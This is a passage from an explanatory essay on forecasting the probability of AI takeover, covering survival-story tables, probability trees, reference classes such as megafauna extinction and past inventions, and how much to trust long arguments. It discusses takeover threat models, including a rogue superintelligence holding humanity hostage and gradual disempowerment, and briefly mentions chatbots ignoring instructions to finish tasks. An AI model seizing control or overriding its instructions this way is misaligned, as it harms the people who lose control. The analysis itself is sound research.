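| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Even a forecaster who gives every story between 5% and 25% ends up with a range of 32% to 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower end, but 0.75⁴ is 32%.)

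In this table, "destruction" covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. If AI systems took over the government but left people free in their private lives, Cappelen and colleagues would call that survival. A forecaster who accepted every number in a row could therefore give takeover a higher probability than the last column shows.

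### The same form with a lower answer

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk of destruction is significant, at 5% or more. They argue that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, anyone who puts the total risk below 5% must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight.

Bentham's Bulldog has that confidence. His five escapes have the same form as the survival stories, but he estimates a 2.6% risk, mainly because he gives his two alignment stages a combined 91% chance of success. Raising the alignment fan's chance of successful alignment from 50% to 91% would lower the fan's total risk from 21.6% to 3.9%. Listing survival stories doesn't by itself favour a high or low estimate, so people who disagree about the total have to argue about figures like the 91%.

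It can also become an argument about whether the list is complete. The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that humanity might survive in some way that the four stories leave out, such as aligned AI systems restraining misaligned ones. If so, multiplying the four probabilities of failure gives only an upper bound on the risk. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle and add Dung's example as a fifth story. A fifth story with a 50% chance of working when the others failed would halve every total in the table.

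They doubt that much else is missing. Someone who lists the likely reasons for a friend to skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, will usually have included the real one. This comparison somewhat favours their view, because people know from experience why friends skip parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

The upper bound also depends on each safeguard being enough by itself, which Harms disputes in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He argues that even if almost all superintelligent AI systems were aligned, a single rogue system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all existing life. He also mentions gradual disempowerment, human misuse, and dangers that nobody has thought of. Bentham's Bulldog had counted misuse separately, but rogue systems and gradual disempowerment would raise his estimate for misaligned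 AI if his stages don't already cover them.

### Two calculations that prove too much

The writer Richard Hanania used the disjunctive formula against AI doom. If there are ten objections to it, and each has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Harms's hundred-year example, in which a 99% chance of surviving each year left a 63% chance of disaster, uses the same formula. Unlike Harms, Hanania meant his calculation seriously. Hanania's calculation requires all ten objections to fail for doom to occur, whereas Harms's requires humanity to get through all hundred years to survive.

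Hanania's 89% assumes that the objections are independent, and they probably aren't. Someone who wrongly thinks that intelligence brings little power may be wrong about several of them at once. If the ten objections were either all right or all wrong, the chance that at least one was right would be only 20%. The 89% also assumes that each objection, if right, would be enough to prevent doom, but many would only make it less likely. But doom might not happen even if all ten objections were wrong, so the remaining 11% would be an upper limit on the risk if the other assumptions held.

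The simplest test of the method is to apply it to the opposite conclusion. Ten reasons to expect doom, each with a 20% chance of being both right and sufficient, would give doom an 89% chance by the same arithmetic, but doom and survival can't both be 89% likely. Anyone can also raise the result by adding more reasons, and with twenty the formula gives 99%.

Harms's figure depends on how he divides time. A 99% chance of surviving each decade would mean a 10% risk of disaster over the century, while a 99% chance of surviving each month would make disaster almost certain.

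The years aren't independent either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is dangerous, with a 10% risk of disaster every year, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in Harms's example, but the risk over the century is only 10%. Each safe year makes it more likely that superintelligence is harmless, which lowers the risk for the next year.

### Choosing a fair breakdown

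A probability tree that follows both outcomes at every fork avoids giving either side a longer chain of steps. Here is an example with invented numbers: an 80% chance that someone builds systems capable of takeover by a given date, a 40% chance that those systems are misaligned if built, and a 30% chance that people fail to contain them if they are misaligned.

| Branch | Calculation | Probability |
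|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the systems | 20% | 20% |
| The systems are aligned | 80% × 60% | 48% |
| They are misaligned, but people contain them | 80% × 40% × 70% | 22.4% |
| They are misaligned, and people fail to contain them | 80% × 40% × 30% | 9.6% |

Takeover here requires three events in sequence, so there are three ways to survive, one at each fork. Calculating the probability of takeover directly or from the probability of survival must give the same answer, because both methods use the same forks and the probabilities of the four branches add up to 100%.

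A new route to takeover goes on the branch where it would happen. To include Harms's lone rogue, a reader could split the 48% branch, where most AI is aligned, and give the rogue a 10% chance of taking over. That moves 4.8 percentage points from survival to takeover, raising the total probability of takeover to 14.4%. A sceptic who thinks aligned AI would stop the rogue can lower the 10% without changing the rest of the tree.

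A reader who has listed routes to takeover and ways of keeping control separately can compare the two lists, as long as both use the same outcome and deadline. Suppose the routes to takeover add up to 5% and the ways of keeping control to 80%. The remaining 15% belongs to futures on neither list, or to mistakes in the numbers. Counting all of it as survival or all of it as takeover would favour one side of the debate. The reader could instead ask a pessimist to describe some of the missing takeovers and a sceptic to describe some of the missing escapes, then estimate the probability of those too.

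## Base rates for an event that has never happened

A forecaster who breaks a takeover into steps or routes still judges each one from the details of a story. Forecasters can instead start from a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called a reference class. For AI takeover, people have chosen classes as different as failed prophecies and the extinction of the mammoth, so their starting estimates differ widely.

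### Where the method works

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman formed a team to write a school course on decision-making, and they expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long similar teams had taken. The expert estimated that 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, as Kahneman recalls in McKinsey Quarterly. Kahneman's team took eight years. He calls the close match a fluke, but argues that a well-chosen class of similar cases will give a roughly correct answer.

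Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each problem as unique and ignore the statistics of the past. They take an inside view, basing their forecasts on plans and scenarios, and the forecasts are too optimistic. Yudkowsky describes two supporting experiments in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, and those without such plans expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished three days early on average. In the other, Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days before the deadline but handed them in one day before, which was when they said they usually finished.

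Governments now use the method for large construction projects. Planners typically overestimate demand for new railways by 51%, according to *The outside view*, and forecasters have used records of past projects to adjust the estimates for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram. In 2005, the American Planning Association recommended using the method alongside ordinary forecasts, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

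In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing the height of a woman you have never seen. The average for women in her city is a good first guess, but learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team is a reason to raise it.

*The Outside View isn't magic* explains why the outside view helps with plans. A planner's model of a project leaves things out, and planners tend to err in the same direction. Comparing many past plans with their results reveals both faults. Nobody can make that comparison for takeover forecasts. But AI companies' intentions to solve alignment before they build dangerous systems are plans, so the research gives some reason to expect the alignment work to run late, whatever one thinks of takeover scenarios.

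### No past case and no surviving witness

For natural plagues, forecasters can start from a historical base rate. *The Extinction Tournament* uses centuries of records to derive a rate of about 25% per century, or roughly 20% by 2100, which a forecaster can then lower because medicine has improved. AI takeover has no such record, and waiting will not produce much of one. If AI has killed nobody by 2100, that will be only weak evidence for people who put the risk at 0.4% over people who put it at 3%, since the first group gave that outcome a 99.6% chance and the second gave it 97%.

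The frequency of smaller disasters can partly substitute for the missing base rate. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* looks at sudden disasters that killed at least 1% of the population and finds that their frequency falls roughly in proportion to their severity. Disasters that kill 10% happen about once in 500 years. If the same rule held up to 100%, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 5,000 each year, or about 1% in fifty years. But that rate implies about 60 extinctions over the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed. The rule must therefore break down somewhere short of extinction, unless modern dangers are far greater than ancient ones.

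Survival is hard to use as evidence, though, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Suppose a thousand planets each develop seven dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 932 planets survive all seven. If the chance is 30%, about 82 do. In both cases, people on every surviving planet have seen seven technologies and no extinctions.

Philosophers disagree about what the survivors can conclude. Some argue that a clean record can't be evidence of safety if every observer was bound to see one. Others reply that survival was 11 times as likely with the safer technologies, which makes it evidence like any other. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and is still alive after they all shoot. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that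 they missed on purpose.

The difficulty is smaller for takeover than for extinction, because people can survive a takeover and remember it. Machines have never taken over, which is some evidence against a future takeover, but almost all of that evidence comes from years when no machine was capable of one.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made what he believes was the first attempt to collect reference classes for superhuman AGI. He describes it as a rough exercise that depends on many subjective choices. His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets the classes. He intends them as starting points for further adjustment.

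The table gives his fifty-year figures for four of the classes. He weights the estimates within each class by how relevant he thinks they are.

| Reference class | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Earlier inventions | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

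**New dominant species.** Half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) and 67% of megafauna genera (groups of related species) died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. He therefore also divides the 50% by eight, which gives 6.25%, and by the roughly 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%. He also includes invasive mammals. Each predator that people introduce to an island raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters make no difference.

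The megafauna disappeared over thousands of years, so he has to convert these figures to a fifty-year period. If AI changes the world no faster than a new animal species did, the human-based figures fall to about zero. If the speed of change depends on computation instead, AI could match the whole human record within fifty years. He weights the two assumptions equally.

The class of known extinction threats includes large asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and nuclear war. None has wiped out humanity, so estimates of their probability are extrapolated from smaller events or from physics. The highest estimate comes from a curve for deaths in bioterrorist attacks. Freitas-Groff thinks this class probably underestimates the risk from AI, because a system that pursues goals could kill survivors whom an asteroid would miss by chance. It could also overestimate the risk, because scientists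 have checked these threats more thoroughly than anyone has checked AI.

**Product defects.** Manufacturers recall 58.5% of American car models within fifty years, but only 8.2% for a fault that could kill. Regulators or makers withdraw 1.35% of new drugs for safety reasons. Recalls cover 0.021% of meat by weight, and Freitas-Groff puts the chance of dying from it at about one in five billion. The figures differ so much because recalls are far more common than deaths. Neither is much like an AI system escaping control, and Freitas-Groff considers product defects one of the least informative classes.

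He has even less confidence in a reference class of accidents involving existing AI systems. AI had directly killed so few people that none of the curves he used to extrapolate to eight billion deaths passed a goodness-of-fit test.

Freitas-Groff also estimates that AGI would control 5% to 60% of the resources now available to people. He counts things like the half of the world's land that humans use, the assets of companies and governments, and the share of work that machines could do. This estimate isn't a probability of takeover as defined here, because an expected share of 20% could mean a 20% chance that AI controls everything or a certainty that it controls a fifth. The estimate also includes control by AI systems that run things with people's approval, as governments do.

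### How the choice of average changes the answer

When Freitas-Groff combines all his reference classes, the probability of extinction within fifty years is 3.75% using the arithmetic mean and 0.03% using the geometric mean. The choice of mean therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than 100.

If two reference classes have equal weight, and one gives a probability of 10% and the other 0.001%, their arithmetic mean is about 5%, since the low figure hardly affects it. Their geometric mean is 0.1%, because it differs from each figure by the same factor, in this case 100.

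Whether to use the arithmetic or the geometric mean depends on how a reader interprets the reference classes. A reader might think that AI will turn out to resemble either a new species or an asteroid, with a 50% chance of each. That reader's credence is the arithmetic mean of the two base rates, because each rate has a 50% chance of applying. Another reader might treat the classes as poor measurements of a single underlying risk, each likely to be too high or too low by a large factor. The geometric mean makes more sense for that reader.

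For control of resources, Freitas-Groff reports an arithmetic mean of 16% and a geometric mean of 26%. The 26% looks like a mistake, because his geometric means for the four underlying classes are 0.014%, 56%, 29% and 9%, which combine to about 5% with equal weights. He says new species, the class at 0.014%, count the most, so the combined figure should be even lower.

### Seven inventions or eighty

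The class of earlier inventions contains no extinctions at all, but it doesn't follow that the estimate should be zero. Someone who has tossed a strange coin three times and seen no heads shouldn't conclude that heads are impossible. Freitas-Groff starts from a prior called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which works as if he had already seen half a disaster and half a safe invention. After k extinctions in n threatening inventions, the estimated risk for the next one is

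(0.5 + k) / (1 + n),

and with no extinctions it is

0.5 / (n + 1).

The last column below shows how high the risk per invention could be before the chance of a clean record fell to 1%. For n inventions, that risk is 1 − 0.01^(1/n).

| Threatening inventions so far | Estimated risk for the next | Risk at which a clean record has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 90% |
| 7 | 6% | 48% |
| 9 | 5% | 40% |
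| 80 | 0.6% | 5.6% |

Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story that ended in something like extinction. This implies a total of about 81 if each invention is counted separately, or about 9 if similar ones are grouped. He also estimated what share of today's emerging technologies carry plausible claims of extinction risk and applied that share to the past, which implies a total of about 7.

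The base rate for this class is therefore close to what the dispute is about, which is how often a technology with a coherent extinction story goes on to cause extinction. None has so far, but the estimate depends on how strictly the person counting judges coherence. A strict reader might count only nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and get 17%. Someone who thinks people in the past could reasonably have feared extinction from dynamite and poison gas would count those too, and get a lower estimate.

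The prior also matters a great deal when every case has the same result. A uniform prior, which treats every level of risk as equally likely, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n cases without the event, or 11% for seven inventions and 1.2% for eighty. A prior of 1%, held as firmly as if it rested on ten cases, gives 0.6% and 0.1%. Freitas-Groff expects his own figures for this class to be too high, because they start from 50% and ignore how long humans have already survived.

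The record is also incomplete. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 without ending humanity, but they still exist. Counting them as a safe invention assumes that any such catastrophe would already have happened.

### “The world changes slowly”

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 study of forecasters who disagreed about AI. The sceptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to species that met a more intelligent one.

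Predicting slow change works very well for most decades, but the economist Robin Hanson has collected the exceptions. By his figures, the human population doubled every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 860 years once they farmed. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. If we count farming and industry as the only two transitions in the past 10,000 years, a transition began in 0.2% of decades.

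That rate is a fair starting point for someone who knows nothing about the coming decade. It is much less useful to someone who already expects AI to outperform people at most work, because almost none of the decades counted had a comparable invention. That person needs to know what happens after a transition starts, and there are only two or three examples.

Those examples still give the sceptic some support. Farming took thousands of years to spread. American factories took about four decades to adopt electric motors after the first power stations opened, because owners had to rebuild the factories to suit the motors. The comparison is good if AI systems need new buildings, machines and laws before they can control much. It is weaker for a takeover through existing computers, since software can spread in hours.

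The relevance of the megafauna's extinction also depends on how fast AI would act. The megafauna died out slowly in calendar time, so a forecaster who accepts their extinction as a precedent but expects AI to act no faster than early humans should still give human extinction within fifty years a probability close to zero.

### Past predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and none of those predictions has come true. Yudkowsky describes an argument by a commenter called taw, who put belief in a technological singularity in the class of “beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil” and gave that class a success rate of 0%. *On AI Doom* considers the argument reasonable if every generation did have well-argued fears of Armageddon. It cites the historian Thomas Macaulay, who said that earlier generations had warned of society's decline “with just as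 much apparent reason” as his own. But it raises the question of whether those earlier fears concerned the end of humanity.

Even if every past prediction has failed, an estimate of zero isn't justified. With 200 failed predictions and no successes, the formula used for inventions gives 0.25%. Observer selection is also strongest here, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The recorded success rate for extinction predictions would therefore be 0% whether the world was safe or dangerous.

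The success rate for predictions of a new world that leaves people alive depends on which predictions taw counts. Anyone who had expected farming or steam power to transform human life would have been right, and Szilard's fear of atomic bombs came true within twelve years. Taw could exclude these cases because they rested on observation or physics rather than revelation. But people who argue that AI is a risk also say their argument rests on evidence about how such systems work, so the same criterion might exclude it too.

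Failed predictions are better evidence about the people making them. If people predict doom in every age regardless of the facts, today's predictions should count for little, just as a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is weak evidence of a fire. But a useless alarm is no reason to think a fire is less likely than you would have thought without it. Likewise, the failed-prophecy argument can be a reason to disregard Coxon's warning or Hubinger's 10%, but not to lower the estimate below what a person would have reached by looking at AI directly.

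### More capable species

The opposite starting point is familiar in writing on AI. Bostrom argues that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas because humans have cleverer brains, and that humanity's fate could likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence.

Humans are the only clear case of intelligence giving one species control over others. Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Intelligence may bring control only above a threshold that only humans have crossed, in which case AI might cross it too. Or human control might depend on something else, such as language or large cooperative groups. With only one example, nobody can tell which explanation is right by counting cases.

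The base rate depends as much on which victims are chosen for comparison as on which conqueror. Humans wiped out half of megafauna species, but Freitas-Groff's projection for all mammals over the next hundred years is 16%. People are large and slow to reproduce, as mammoths were, but they are also numerous and widespread, like mice, and able to plan a defence.

Humans also killed other animals by hunting them, spreading diseases and taking over their land, and AI systems would have no reason to hunt for food. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all ways a species expands without regard for its neighbours, and AI could do that too. A bigger difference is that people choose how to train AI systems, can test them beforehand and can switch off the early ones, while mammoths had no such control over humans. How much this control reduces the risk depends on how hard alignment is, which can't be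 settled by the analogy.

Regional differences in megafauna extinctions may be more useful than the overall rate. Humans wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had lived alongside early humans as humans became more capable. If the pattern carries over to AI, it supports both critics such as Collier, who think gradual progress would give people time to adapt, and the worry about a sudden jump in capability.

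The precedent of humans and gorillas is stronger for loss of control than for extinction, because gorillas are still alive but live where humans let them. Someone who relies on this analogy should probably give AI takeover a much higher probability than human extinction.

Pessimists can also point to other precedents. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with historical events. A collection like this is a good answer to someone who thinks such things can't happen, but it doesn't supply a base rate, because that would also require counting the times a stronger party could have seized control and didn't.

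### Who has to prove what

Each starting point implies a view about which side has the burden of proof. Someone who starts from slow change and failed prophecies expects pessimists to make their case, and will keep believing that people are safe if they don't. If the starting point is the extinction of the mammoths, optimists are the ones who have to show why people would fare better.

In a court, the burden of proof decides who loses when neither side is convincing. Probability estimates have no such rule, so putting the burden of proof on one side amounts to adopting an unstated prior. To reach 20%, a person who starts at a 0.1% probability of takeover needs evidence that is 250 times as likely if a takeover is coming as if one isn't. By the same reasoning, a person who starts at 50% will fall to 20% after seeing evidence that is only four times as likely if no takeover is coming.

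A burden of proof makes more sense as a rule for action. Governments require drug companies to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, even though most people have no idea beforehand how likely serious harm is. A government could require the same of AI developers without taking a view on whether the right credence is 1% or 20%.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls the exchange of rival reference classes “reference class tennis”. Taw compared AI to failed prophecies and predicted that nothing would happen. Hanson responded with the history of growth and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to carry on as before will look far too cautious. Whatever happened, the person who turned out to be right could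 then say that AI had obviously belonged in their class.

Yudkowsky accepts base rates for homework. A student who has finished three assignments a day or two before the deadline will probably do so again, because the new assignment is as similar to the past ones as they are to each other. Farming, the origin of life and the Book of Daniel aren't alike in this way, and experiments on homework don't show that people should pick one as the reference class for AI and stop thinking about how AI works. Yudkowsky also suspects that people choose a class because it supports a conclusion they had already reached from the details. He would rather reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

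Hanson replied under the essay that he had never tried to end the discussion and had offered many arguments besides the growth figures. Yudkowsky accepted that this was usually true. Hanson's more substantial point was that the inside and outside views are two ends of a scale. Reasoning about causes also relies on general categories, such as “intelligence” and “self-improving”, and he asked how well people had made predictions using those categories. In his view, arguing from causes doesn't avoid the problem of choosing comparable cases, because people need past cases to know which causes matter.

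Yudkowsky's objection also applies to his own side. The case of mammoths and humans is no more similar to AI than farming is, so anyone who rejects the history of growth as too different from AI should also give little weight to the fate of the megafauna.

Freitas-Groff accepts that there is plenty of room to argue over reference classes, but thinks the exercise can be informative. Some classes are more relevant than others, and comparing them shows which ones a person needs in order to defend a high or low probability. In his collection, the only figure that puts extinction well above even odds comes from the loss of megafauna. In an interview reproduced in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman called Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford the expert on choosing a class, and thought he would probably recommend using more than one and thinking further if they disagree. The classes for takeover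 disagree by several orders of magnitude, so base rates alone can't settle its probability.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers have known about this difficulty since the nineteenth century, when the logician John Venn asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, was to live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the classes of Englishmen, fifty-year-olds, people with tuberculosis, and many others. Each class has its own survival rate, and the statistics don't determine which rate applies to Smith.

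The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, that might be fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis. Narrowing the class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them, and for AI takeover, a little narrowing leaves none. The class “new technologies” has thousands of members, “technologies that might kill everyone” has between two and eighty, and “machines that outperform humans at everything” has none.

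Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that the problem also affects people who treat probabilities as credences rather than frequencies. If any coherent set of credences is acceptable, a person may assign almost any probability to Smith's survival. If credences ought to fit the evidence, the person has to decide which facts about Smith should count, and so must still choose a reference class. Hájek's answer is that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. On this view, there is a probability of surviving given that someone is fifty, and another given that they have tuberculosis, but Smith has no single probability of surviving that is independent of any condition.

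On Hájek's view, 6% and 0.6% can both be correct estimates for AI, one given that it resembles seven past inventions and the other given that it resembles eighty. A person who has to act still needs to decide which comparison to rely on. But the approach at least clarifies that two people with these estimates should argue about whether AI has more in common with the atomic bomb or with dynamite.

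## How much weight to give a long argument or a number

A person who has judged the steps, counted the routes and picked a base rate still has to decide how far to trust the reasoning. An argument for a 20% chance of takeover may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, and so may an argument that people are safe. Someone who finds no fault in the case for takeover may therefore settle on a probability far below what it implies.

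### A formula for doubt

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really a conditional probability, because it holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

P(A) is the probability the reader gives to the argument being right. P(X | not A) is the probability the reader would give to the catastrophe if the argument turned out to be wrong.

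Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's probability should then be just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

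For AI takeover, people mostly use the formula to lower an estimate. Suppose that a sound argument would imply a 20% risk and that the fallback is close to zero. A forecaster who ends up at 0.12%, the median of the sceptical group, then has a trust of

0.12% / 20% = 0.6%.

### Whether anyone can defend a trust of 0.6%

Trusting an argument at 0.6% means expecting only about one in 167 arguments that look this good to be sound. Ordinary technical work is much more reliable than that. Ord and colleagues cite a study suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Another study found flaws in 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Even among working spreadsheets, audits found errors in about 88% and none in the other 12%.

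But nobody can test a theory of takeover the way researchers can test a drug or recalculate a spreadsheet. Several moderate doubts can also add up to very low trust in an argument. If an argument relies on five independent assumptions, and each has a 36% chance of being right, all five are right only 0.6% of the time. This reasoning applies only to assumptions treated as certain in the 20% estimate, such as that it makes sense to describe future AI systems as having goals. A sceptic who doubts that alignment is difficult counts that doubt twice if the estimate already includes the chance that alignment is easy.

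The forecaster may also disagree about what the argument would imply if it were sound. If it would imply a probability of only 2%, a final answer of 0.12% requires 6% trust in the argument, which is much easier to defend. But the 20% is the worried group's final answer, so it presumably already includes some doubt. If the argument would imply 50% to someone who trusted it completely, the forecaster's trust in it falls to 0.24%.

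The fallback matters as much as the trust. The table shows the final probability when a sound argument would imply 20%.

| Trust in the argument | Fallback 0% | Fallback 1% | Fallback 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 2% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 18% | 18.1% | 18.5% |

Someone with a fallback of 1% who ignores the argument completely will still be at 1%, well above 0.12%. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a forecaster at 0.12% needs a reason to think takeover very unlikely as well as a reason to distrust the argument for it. Base rates might provide that reason, but of Freitas-Groff's two combined figures for extinction within fifty years, one is lower than 0.12% (0.03%) and the other is higher (3.75%).

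### Arguments for safety can fail too

A small doubt about an argument has a large effect on a tiny probability and almost none on a moderate one. If a reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that an argument for 20% is unsound, their final estimate must be between 19.98% and 20.08%, whatever probability they would give if the argument were unsound. They would have to distrust the argument heavily to go from 20% to 0.12%, though a little distrust is enough to rule out an answer of zero.

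Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that analysis, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The analysis did contain a mistake, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which any living observer would see however high the risk was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was lower than the original, so as far as anyone knows, the analysis was flawed but its conclusion that the collider was safe was correct.

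*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the more powerful Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. The chance of a mistake in the physics must be far larger than that. Ord and colleagues were more impressed by the collider's written safety case because it combined three arguments, each of which would still work if the previous one failed. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 1% chance that both are.

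Some people are just as certain about AI. The podcaster Prakash Narayanan, quoted by Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". His main argument is that AI is a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this will stop any one system from taking control of the future. If there is a 1% chance that he is wrong, and a 5% chance of doom if he is, the chance of doom is 0.05%, which is lower than most people's estimates but not zero. People who are nearly certain of doom have the same problem. If Yampolskiy allowed a 1% chance that his argument was unsound, with a 50% chance of survival in that case, his estimate of humanity's chance of survival would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

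Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their formula would make even dropping a pencil look too risky, since nobody can rule out that it will destroy the world. They reply that nobody has suggested how a pencil could do this, so not dropping it seems equally dangerous and the two risks cancel out. People have suggested how AI could take over, so a sceptic has to say what is wrong with those suggestions.

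### Reasons to distrust the case for takeover

Long arguments about the future have often been wrong, even when their authors could calculate. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares today's AI forecasts with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted in 1968 that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and with the computer simulations of *The Limits to Growth*. Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing, but farmers grew far more food than he expected. A takeover forecast could fail in the same way if it gets AI progress right and underestimates how people respond. (*The Limits to Growth* is a weaker example, because its main simulation put the collapse in the twenty-first century.)

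Recht also thinks that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what AI companies already want to build. If so, the scenarios' predictions about AI abilities deserve more trust, since companies with trillions of dollars are trying to make them come true. But this doesn't make the predictions that people will lose control any more likely, because no company would knowingly plan that.

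Thorstad, who gave the lowest overall estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers (0.00002%), argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* that estimates of existential risk from sources such as climate change have tended to shrink as people looked into them. He also argues that concern has moved towards risks that are harder to check. This pattern is a reason to expect estimates of AI risk to fall too, though a risk that is hard to check can still be large.

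The concepts in the argument may also be too vague to support a long chain of reasoning. Ben Garfinkel, another of Carlsmith's reviewers who gave a low probability, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2020 that the classic arguments relied on abstract ideas and thought experiments, and that few people had tried hard to find faults in them. Yet Garfinkel had also helped write a 2017 spoof paper claiming that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because "larger" might refer to height, weight or volume. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, uses the spoof to answer Pinker's complaint that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep increasing. Alexander argues that a cruise ship is bigger than both a tall, thin person and a short, fat one, though it may be unclear which of the two people is bigger.

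Alexander's reply works well for "intelligence", because the dispute is about systems far beyond human ability. It works less well for "misaligned" or "power-seeking". A chatbot that ignores an instruction in order to finish a task is a borderline case of both, and people disagree about whether such cases are early signs of a takeover or ordinary software faults.

People who study the subject may also have been inclined to believe the argument from the start. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give several reasons to suspect this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Many people become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world, and in parts of the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. The professional forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that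 has worried about AI for years.

Suppose a sound argument convinces half the people who hear it, an unsound one convinces a tenth, and only the people who are convinced go on to study the subject. Nearly every specialist will believe the argument either way, so their agreement is almost no evidence that it is sound. The share of newcomers who find it convincing would be much better evidence.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies invented the worry to sell their products. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because academics also choose their field and can choose whether to answer a survey.

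### Reasons to trust it more

Sceptics have also made untested predictions, and some have failed. In 2022, the AI researcher Gary Marcus noted that language models couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table that held two after someone added another. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 solved them easily. This is a reason to distrust arguments that AI is about to stop improving, but it is weak evidence about whether people can control the results.

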